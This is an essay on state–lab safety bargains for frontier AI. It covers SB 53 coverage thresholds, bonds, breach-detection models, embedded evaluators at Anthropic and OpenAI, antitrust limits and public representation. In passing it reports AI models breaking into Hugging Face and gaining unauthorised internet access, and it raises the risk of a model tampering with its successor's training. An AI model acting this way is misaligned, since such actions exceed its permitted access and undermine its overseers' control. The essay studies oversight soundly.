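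California could have made its definition easier to update. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents and gave a state department the job of advising them instead. In the same negotiation, they raised the yearly revenue at which a developer faces the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Because the attorney general cannot change the definition, the labs' critics lost a quick way to correct that threshold.

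Letting the state update the rules freely is not obviously better. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policies and acting too late can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is partly a way to gather evidence for later rules.

A lab's position can also weaken suddenly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI called for a stronger law in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. In November the state set out next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An accident like this can give a state a chance to revise outdated terms, but it is dangerous to rely on accidents to keep a law current.

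### Rules for companies or rules for models

One way to avoid outdated thresholds is to regulate developers by size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and a product's safety depends on how the firm runs its whole business. Rules for individual products work better for drugs, which change little after a regulator approves them.

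They use OpenAI's o1-mini as an example of a model that a computing threshold can miss. Released in September 2024, this small model could outperform many larger ones at coding and mathematics, but it was almost certainly too small to be covered by SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Models like it improve when they have more time to work on an answer, and none of that computation counts as training.

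Training computation is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a lab should include the computation used to produce artificial training data, or count a failed run twice if it had to be restarted. If a lab uses a large model to find a better design for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model should be covered. Each possible answer gives a lab some room to stay just below the threshold.

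Rules for companies can also cover risks that do not come from any one model. A lab may fail to protect a secret training method, for example, or run hundreds of small models together in a way that makes them dangerous.

The table compares three ways of deciding who is covered.

| Trigger | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10<sup>26</sup> operations in SB 53 | Efficient training produces a dangerous model below the line |
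| Company spending | $1 billion a year on AI research | A small company builds a dangerous model cheaply |
| Dangerous capability | A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon | Labs avoid looking for the capability |

The risk in the second row will grow if AI development keeps getting cheaper. A lower spending threshold would cover more small companies, but some of them would pose little danger. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Revenue is a worse measure than spending because a revenue threshold would miss a lab that has billions from investors but nothing to sell yet.

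Company spending still seems the best basis for a bargain with the leading labs. There are few of these labs, they have to keep accounts anyway, and they can't easily escape the bargain by training more efficiently. A bargain based on spending would not cover a small newcomer or somebody who copied a dangerous model, so the state would need separate rules for them.

### Scheduled talks and automatic triggers

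A bargain can set a date for the parties to renegotiate. This helps them replace outdated terms, but it does little about a shift in power unless they also agree in advance what happens if the talks fail. If the deal expires, the side that has grown stronger can demand much better terms. If the old terms continue until both sides agree to change them, as with British Telecom's licence, the stronger side gains less from its strength.

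But continuing the old terms would suit a lab whose new models fell below the threshold. The agreement could instead tighten automatically. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> that also halved each year would fall to 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> after three years, unless both sides agreed otherwise. The lab would then have a reason to negotiate in good faith. However, a threshold that tracks a fixed level of danger will cover more and more developers, including many nowhere near the frontier.

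A capability trigger ties an agreement's terms to what a model can do. For instance, a lab might have to strengthen its security once its models could carry out cyberattacks without help. The lab's duties would then grow with its models' abilities, and the state would not have to negotiate new terms each time. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such triggers give labs a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. An agreement could reduce that temptation by assuming a model had crossed the threshold until an outside test showed otherwise.

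Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a more measurable trigger. Labs would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but thought loss had drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab could presumably use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without changing the number. Each lab would also adopt the limits itself and could easily revise them, just as Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause in February.

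### Bonds, laws and charters

A lab could make its promise more credible by depositing money that it would lose if it broke the deal. In the example where the lab's chance rises to 0.7, a bond of about 1.56 units would be enough. With the bond in place, the lab could expect 4.44 from a later fight instead of 6, so it could credibly leave the state 5.56. That is worth 5 today, and adding the current stake would bring the state's total to 6, as much as it could get by fighting. If one unit were worth $20 billion, the bond would be about $31 billion. The lab would get the money back if it kept its promise, so its main cost would be the return it could have earned elsewhere.

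American coal companies post bonds to pay for restoring the land they mine. Some states let large companies promise the money without setting it aside, and three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. So an AI lab's bond should consist of assets held by someone independent of both the lab and the government. If the government held them, it might be tempted to invent a breach. A fixed sum could become trivial to a lab that grew quickly, so shares in the lab would be a better deposit, because their value would rise with the lab's success.

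A state can put money at risk too. In the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress withdrew that treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages for breaking its contracts, though Congress could still change the law. A safety bargain could promise a lab compensation if a later government withdrew certain benefits. It should not compensate the lab for new safety rules, or the public would have to pay whenever it needed more protection.

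A government can also make a law harder to repeal by giving more bodies a veto, but this makes mistakes harder to correct too. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, shows that the mechanism behind preventive war can also explain why politicians insulate policies from their successors even when doing so has serious drawbacks. An administration that expects to lose office might therefore write rigid AI rules that it would dislike if it expected to stay in office. It might be better to make the basic duties hard to repeal and let an independent body update the technical thresholds.

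Company charters can bind a lab's future leaders in a similar way. For example, a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, which could help keep a new chief executive to old commitments. But the company can amend the arrangement, so the state cannot count on it if the owners' interests change. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, which gives the attorney general time to object. A charter would bind a lab more firmly if changing its safety terms required the consent of someone outside the company.

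## How can breaches be detected, and what of developers outside the deal?

A bond or a charter deters a lab from breaking its promises only if somebody notices the breach. The repeated games in earlier sections assumed that everyone sees cheating one period after it starts. If it stays hidden for *k* periods, the cheat collects *T* in each of them before conflict begins. Keeping the deal is then at least as good as cheating when

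*R* ≥ (1 − *δ*<sup>k</sup>) *T* + *δ*<sup>k</sup> *P*,

which means that

*δ* ≥ [(*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)]<sup>1/k</sup>.

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.84 when cheating stays hidden for four periods.

Inspectors may also catch a cheat by chance. In the November 2026 version of his paper, Dasdan compares two kinds of monitoring. Either everyone sees what everyone else does, or a player who cheats sets off a public alarm with probability *ψ* in each period. The threat of conflict after an alarm sustains cooperation when

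(1 − *δ*)(*T* − *R*) ≤ *δψ*(*R* − *P*).

For the same payoffs, this requires a discount factor of at least 1 / (1 + *ψ*). The table compares chance detection with a fixed delay of the same average length.

| Average periods of cheating before detection | Discount factor needed, fixed delay | Discount factor needed, chance detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
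| 12 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Random detection works slightly better because a cheater can never count on a safe period. This is a small reason to prefer surprise inspections to scheduled ones. But Dasdan's result assumes no false alarms, and real inspectors sometimes accuse innocent parties.

Dasdan also graded ten problems of cooperation on five conditions, including how tempting it is to cheat and how hard it is to enforce an agreement. He combined the grades into an index, on which AI governance scores highest, at 3,981. A labour-market problem, in which competing firms use higher productivity to expand output when they and their workers would all be better off with shorter hours, scores 251. Dasdan acknowledges that the index is only a heuristic. The grades are his own judgements, and because each grade counts ten times as much as the one below it, the sixteenfold gap between these scores reflects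 an average difference of 1.2 grades on a four-grade scale. His reasons are more useful than his numbers. Inspectors can visit a chemical plant, but a developer can copy a model instantly and may be able to hide a training run, although large data centres are partly visible.

Labs also use their models internally before they release them, so rivals learn about a new model late. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low enough, no agreement not to outpace safety research can hold. If it is high enough, an agreement can hold even when the firms learn of each other's progress late. At risk levels in between, an agreement holds only if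 the delay is short.

Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. A firm that secretly races for six months while its rival keeps pace with safety research gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work. Once the rival notices, it can race too, but it cannot close the gap. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay before a breach is noticed.

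### What evaluators can see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company developing it, for example by tampering with its successor's training.

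In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic went first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

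METR had already been at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

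The evidence that best shows whether a lab is racing may also help its rivals to race. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on evidence it could not show. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, but they know how much depends on it.

METR also found information that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that its research had "not yet" accelerated by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called a true figure above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early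 warning threshold. A lab that sets its own threshold has a reason to report that it has not quite crossed it.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

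NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who has seen a breach might well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

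Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this plausibly met the White House accord but not Altman's promise. By early December Apollo was complaining too, and its head of research said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called that description a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers feared the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

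The public heard about the dispute within three weeks of the announcement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had stressed Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. That right does not give Apollo any more access, but every evaluator should insist on it, because without it a lab could advertise an inspection in which the evaluator had seen almost nothing.

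### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the study but did not pay it. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to an update in August. Even so, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR could meet the legal standard of independence for financial auditors, thinks it has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

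Social ties matter less if METR keeps publishing unwelcome findings, as it did in November. The lab's power to withdraw access is a more serious problem. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. A lab that intends to break a bargain could end the evaluators' access first. The bargain should therefore treat loss of access as a breach with its own penalty.

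There is good evidence that it matters who hires the inspector. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

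Under the accord, each lab hires its own auditor by the December deadline. The Gujarat results suggest that labs should instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder for AI than for pollution, because few organisations have the skills and one of them, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Rechecking audits would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a small part of the first one's work, chosen without warning.

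### How a lab could check on the state

A lab also needs to know whether the state is keeping its side of the bargain. Some breaches are easy to see, since a legislature cannot secretly repeal preemption or a liability shield. It is harder to tell whether officials inspect a lab's rivals as strictly as they inspect the lab itself, or have passed its secrets to a competitor. A lab that slows down because it was promised that others would too has the most to lose if inspectors are lenient with its rivals.

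A regulator could publish how often it inspected each lab, how long each review took and what penalties it imposed. It would have to keep some details secret, but an official with security clearance and a fixed term could examine them and tell every signatory whether the regulator had treated them alike. The same official could check how the military uses a model, which Anthropic had no direct way to see. These proposals are inferences. The arrangement would also detect breaches without punishing them, so labs would still need a court or a promise of compensation.

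### Developers who have not signed

Even perfect inspection of the signatories would not cover developers outside the deal. A law can bind an American lab that refuses to sign, as the EU's AI Act binds Meta, but it has much less power over a foreign developer that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Chinese open-weight models already have many American users. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a November report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. The chairs found that startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. They called this a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended banning them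 from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The chairs were worried about China, but their findings also matter for safety bargains. If a bargain makes the signatories' models more expensive or delays their release, some customers will switch to models that no bargain covers. A ban on federal contract work would limit that switching, but it would not stop anyone from misusing a model they had already downloaded. The chairs also wanted the United States to build up its own open models. This could win customers back, but American labs also cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

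How much the outsiders weaken a bargain depends on how far behind they are. Suppose they trail the signatories by six months and everyone moves at the same speed. If the signatories pause for two months, they delay any given capability by two months, but if they pause for nine, they delay it by only six, because the outsiders get there first. So a pause cannot delay a capability by more than the signatories' lead. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since followers learn from leaders and might slow down when the leaders do. It also leaves out the benefit of having fewer companies with the most dangerous models.

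### Pausing alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

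That is about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. A small effect is to be expected, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. But the estimate covers only the timing of dangerous capabilities, and six weeks of security work could still make the next model harder to steal. OpenAI's pause, from September 20 to October 1, was shorter, but the company used it to respond to a specific failure in which a research model gained limited internet access.

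Fudenberg and Koh show why a leading lab may hesitate to pause for longer. In one of their examples, both racing and restraint are possible outcomes, and both firms prefer restraint. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, because it gives up its lead and gains only temporary safety. The leader benefits from slowing down if the rival does the same when it catches up. When the risk of disaster is high enough, a leader benefits from a brief slowdown even if the rival never slows down.

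A pause with a fixed end date reveals little about which of these situations a lab is in, since rivals can wait for it to end. Anthropic could learn more by offering to extend its delay for as long as other labs matched it and let evaluators confirm that they had. It would learn something even if they refused. But a lab whose offer was refused would have an excuse to speed up again.

### What the tobacco settlement did about outsiders

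American states faced the problem of companies outside the deal when they settled with the cigarette industry. In November 1998, the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters. In return, the states dropped their lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The two largest companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack. A small manufacturer that had not signed owed the states nothing, so it could charge less and take the signatories' customers.

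The settlement therefore came with a model law, which all 46 states passed. It required every cigarette maker to join the settlement or put money into escrow for each cigarette it sold. The deposit was roughly what the company would have paid as a member, or about 38 cents a pack from 2007, before adjusting for inflation. The company kept the interest and got the deposit back after 25 years, unless a state won a claim against it first. Small firms also had an incentive to join early, because those that did paid nothing on sales up to about their previous market share. More than 40 companies eventually joined.

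States had a strong reason to enforce the rule, because if the signatories lost market share as a result of the settlement, they could reduce their payments to any state that had not diligently enforced its escrow law. But the first version of these laws had a loophole that let a company recover most of its deposit if it sold in only a few states. Outsiders' share of the market grew from less than half a percent in 1997 to about 8 percent in 2003, and the states then closed the loophole.

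A similar rule for AI could require any developer above a certain size to join the bargain or deposit money against the harm its models might do. This proposal is an inference from the tobacco rule. It would work best on companies that sell access to their models, including Chinese ones with American customers. A free download involves no sale, so the state would have to collect the deposit from the business that used the model or the cloud company that ran it. The state could not collect from a criminal with a private copy. The tobacco rule also helped the largest companies keep their market share while they raised prices, and an AI version could protect today's leading labs in the same way.

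Labs might also join for a benefit that outsiders cannot get. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for labs to share computing power and data, and charges a fee that pays for safety research. Two labs that met this way could avoid the fee by dealing directly next time, but the intermediary would then exclude them from later deals. If each lab's half of the fee is 5 and later deals would bring it 8 each period, a lab with a discount factor of 0.9 would save 5 but lose deals with a present value of 72.

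However, sharing resources also speeds up AI development. Kapelko shows that the scheme works only if the research it supports improves safety without making models much more capable. If the research also makes them much more capable, more deals cannot make the scheme work.

### Antitrust limits on agreements between labs

Any agreement between labs must also comply with antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could easily see a joint pause as competitors agreeing to produce less. A good motive may not protect the labs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

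Agreeing on technical standards is safer, unless companies use them to exclude rivals. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote in 1980 against approving plastic pipes. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) that this could violate antitrust law. The companies in the White House accord plan to set standards together, so they have reason to let smaller developers and outside experts take part.

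Companies can usually lobby together for a law without breaking antitrust rules, even a law that would hurt their competitors. States can also authorise restraints on competition if they set out the policy clearly and supervise it actively. Small cigarette makers argued that the tobacco settlement and the escrow laws created a cartel, but the courts mostly upheld them.

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, gives the federal government another route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose, and officials must monitor how the companies carry it out. Labs could probably use this to coordinate security measures.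 A joint slowdown would be harder to justify as national defence, especially to an administration that sees AI as a race with China. Relying on the president's approval would also be risky, since the Justice Department investigated carmakers after they made a deal with California that the White House disliked.

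## Who can bargain on behalf of the public?

A deal between labs and officials can collapse if the people it was meant to protect reject it, even when it complies with antitrust law and includes good inspections. Voters can elect a government that cancels it, residents can block a data centre, and victims can sue. A lab that makes concessions wants these fights to stop, so it needs a counterpart who can get the public to accept the deal.

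Strong unions could bargain on behalf of workers. Schmitter (1974), in *Still the Century of Corporatism?*, defined corporatism by the kind of organisation that does the bargaining. There are only a few of these organisations, with compulsory membership and a clear hierarchy, and the state recognises each one and gives it a monopoly on representing its part of society. In return, they accept some control over how they choose leaders and what they demand. Sweden's union confederation, which could veto large strikes, fit this definition fairly closely.

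Schmitter contrasted corporatism with pluralism, in which any number of voluntary groups compete for members without a licence from the state. Under pluralism, the public can protest, but no group can make an agreement on its behalf. Yet Schmitter's corporatist countries included the dictatorships in Spain and Portugal as well as Sweden and the Netherlands. An organisation with a monopoly on representation can commit its members to a bargain partly because no other group can represent them, so its acceptance is weak evidence that they agree.

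### Why labs organise more easily

In *Two Logics of Collective Action* (1980), the German sociologists Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal argued that business starts with an advantage over workers. A firm already puts a great deal of capital under one management and can merge with other firms, while workers remain separate people. Workers also have to weigh pay against safety, free time and job security, which they can only do by talking to each other, whereas firms can mostly compare their options by profit. A union has to persuade its members to strike at their own expense, but each firm can hurt a government by deciding on its own not to invest.

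The public is even more scattered than the workers Offe and Wiesenthal had in mind. Suppose a safety rule would cost five labs $2 billion in total and spare 250 million adults $5 billion of expected harm. Each lab would lose $400 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while each adult would gain only $20, too little to justify spending an afternoon reading the rule.

But firms also compete, and Wolfgang Streeck later found that German business associations were more fragmented than German unions. AI labs are few enough to meet easily, but they still may not agree. They disagreed about California's SB 53 and have paid for opposing election campaigns.

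### The candidates

| Candidate | Whom it represents | What it can withhold | Can it deliver consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Voters, on every issue at once | Legal permission, contracts, public money | Yes, until a successor changes the law |
| Unions | Their members, about a tenth of American employees | Labour | Usually, through ratification votes and no-strike clauses |
| Advocacy groups | Donors and supporters | Endorsements, and sometimes a lawsuit | No, supporters can join another group |
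| AI company employees | Themselves | Scarce skills | Not without an organisation |
| Citizens' assembly | A random sample of the public | Nothing | Only if a government or a referendum adopts its proposals |

Elected governments have the best claim to bargain for the public, but people vote on taxes, wars and many other issues along with AI. Polls isolate opinion on AI better. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The question did not specify the rules or what people might lose through a delay, such as an earlier cure for a disease. The result shows a strong general preference, but a negotiator could not treat it as consent to particular terms.

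### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also try to influence who gets elected. According to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), Leading the Future is a $140 million network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Much of its money came from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Its main opponent, Public First, supports regulation. AI Directory reports that Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, had $50 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, so voters who wanted stricter rules were relying partly on another lab's money.

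Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in suggesting that the attacks helped Bores, but the industry's spending did not put an opponent of regulation in his place.

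By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of the money in competitive races backed losers. The AI super PACs also lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

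A high overall success rate would be weak evidence of a committee's influence. A committee that backs 95 certain winners and five candidates with even chances can expect to win 97 or 98 races without changing a vote. Most of the ads that researchers collected did not discuss AI, so even a victory would not have shown that voters shared the industry's view of regulation.

### Unions and advocacy groups

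Unions have already won limits on AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters got a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI and from crediting AI as a writer. But that contract protects writers' work, and few unions could ask members to give up months of pay over a model's ability to help design a biological weapon. A strike in a school or a film studio would also barely affect a lab. Electricians who build data centres have more leverage, but they have good reason to want more data centres because building them is their work.

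Unions can support a wider coalition. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Such different groups can agree that humans should stay in charge of AI, but they may disagree about which concessions to accept.

The same problem affects the largest public campaign. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks people to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Online creators who advertise more than 300 million subscribers lead the campaign, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers. The subscriber total includes people who have not signed, and it counts many people more than once because they follow several of the creators. The campaign could help elect a government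 that wants a slowdown, but if that government settled for outside audits instead, the creators could not commit their followers to accept the deal. Even the professional advocates were quarrelling over strategy by November, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026).

Local campaigners have more tangible leverage because they can hold up data centre construction. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, credits them with pausing construction in the Netherlands and Chile. AI Directory cites a Data Center Watch count of $64 billion in projects that opposition has blocked or delayed. But residents often object to a data centre's water use or its effect on their electricity bills, so a company could win them over with cheaper power without making its models any safer.

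Customers can refuse to buy. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, model users who decide whether to adopt an AI product, sometimes by following media reports about its developer. Suppose everyone follows reports that are right with probability *q*. A safe developer then wins a customer with probability *q* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*. If a customer is worth *b* and safety costs *c*, safety pays when

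(2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*.

With *b* at 10 and *c* at 4, the reports have to be right more than 70 percent of the time. Users also have to pay for good reporting, and once nearly every product is safe, they do better to stop paying and trust everyone, which makes cutting corners profitable again. In the model, an unsafe product harms only the person who adopts it. A boycott is a much weaker defence against a catastrophe, which would also hurt people who had never used the product.

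### AI company employees

Lab employees can withhold labor that their employers cannot easily replace. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. He returned within days. In 2018, Google let a military AI contract expire after thousands of employees protested.

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' request in July 2026 for the means to slow AI development, was a much milder use of that power. It had 1,324 signatories by early August, according to the programmer Willison. When 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them were anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Someone who is afraid to be named is unlikely to join a public strike. The Decoder points out that the signatories also disagree among themselves.

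OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the statement, and Altman said, according to Axios, that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so it is poor evidence of what employees would demand against their employers' wishes. Many employees also own shares in their companies and could lose a lot of money in a pause. They would be useful witnesses in a negotiation because they can tell when a lab is breaking its promises, but they have no public mandate and no union to hold one another to a deal.

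### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together a random sample of people to hear experts, deliberate and make recommendations. Its members don't need donors or re-election, so they are harder to lobby than politicians. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and 66 percent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

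The assemblies had similar authority, but Ireland put the question to a referendum, whose result politicians could not easily ignore. An assembly on AI would be good at choosing between options such as slower releases and greater risk, but less suited to supervising how that choice is carried out, because its members disperse when the assembly ends.

### Would the deal be capture?

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading labs settled the unpublished review framework with White House officials in August, and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Corporatism makes the danger of capture worse because the state chooses which organisations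 to recognise.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) thought that the close relationships that make regulation work well also make capture easier, because a flexible agency can become too sympathetic to the company it regulates. In an example they took from the political scientist John Scholz, a factory and an agency that cooperate remove 100 tons of sulphur for $2 million. If the agency instead enforces every detail and the factory does only what it must, they remove 75 tons for $3 million.

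Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a weight *α* that the agency puts on the firm's payoff, leaving 1 − *α* for its own. Take the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, where a cheat gets 5, its cooperative partner gets 0 and open conflict gives each side 1. An agency that overlooks cheating values the outcome at

(1 − *α*) × 0 + *α* × 5 = 5*α*,

while enforcement is worth 1. It will look away if *α* is above 0.2. So with these numbers, a regulator can put almost four fifths of its weight on the public's interest and still tolerate cheating.

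### A third seat at the table

Their remedy, tripartism, gives a public interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. The group can punish a firm directly, or punish a regulator that fails to act. If public criticism lowers the agency's payoff by 2 whenever it overlooks cheating, the agency will overlook cheating only if *α* exceeds 0.6.

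Their clearest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative would accompany the inspector, attend the meetings afterwards and could bring a case if the inspector did not. By the time they wrote, most Australian states had adopted something close to this. The Bangladesh Accord similarly gave unions the right to take clothing brands to arbitration.

Ayres and Braithwaite would let either the state or a council of public interest groups choose who gets the seat. But an administration could pick a friendly group, and established groups could shut out a newcomer. The group can also be captured once it has the seat. For example, a safety organisation that relies on one lab's donations might be strict only with the others. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore make the seat contestable, so that rival groups can see the same information, accuse the group in the seat of being too lenient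 and take its place.

Information about an AI model's weaknesses could help an attacker or a competitor, so the state could not share it with every member of every group that represents the public. If only a few people with security clearance saw it, outsiders could not easily judge whether those people were doing their job. A partial solution would be to give two groups with different funders seats in the negotiations, pay for their work with public money, replace one of them every few years, and let each publish its disagreements without revealing the secret information behind them.

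The right to sue also needs limits. Labs make concessions partly to get predictability, which they would lose if a group could reopen the terms in court. Letting a group sue only over breaches of the agreed terms would make the deal more binding without making it less predictable.

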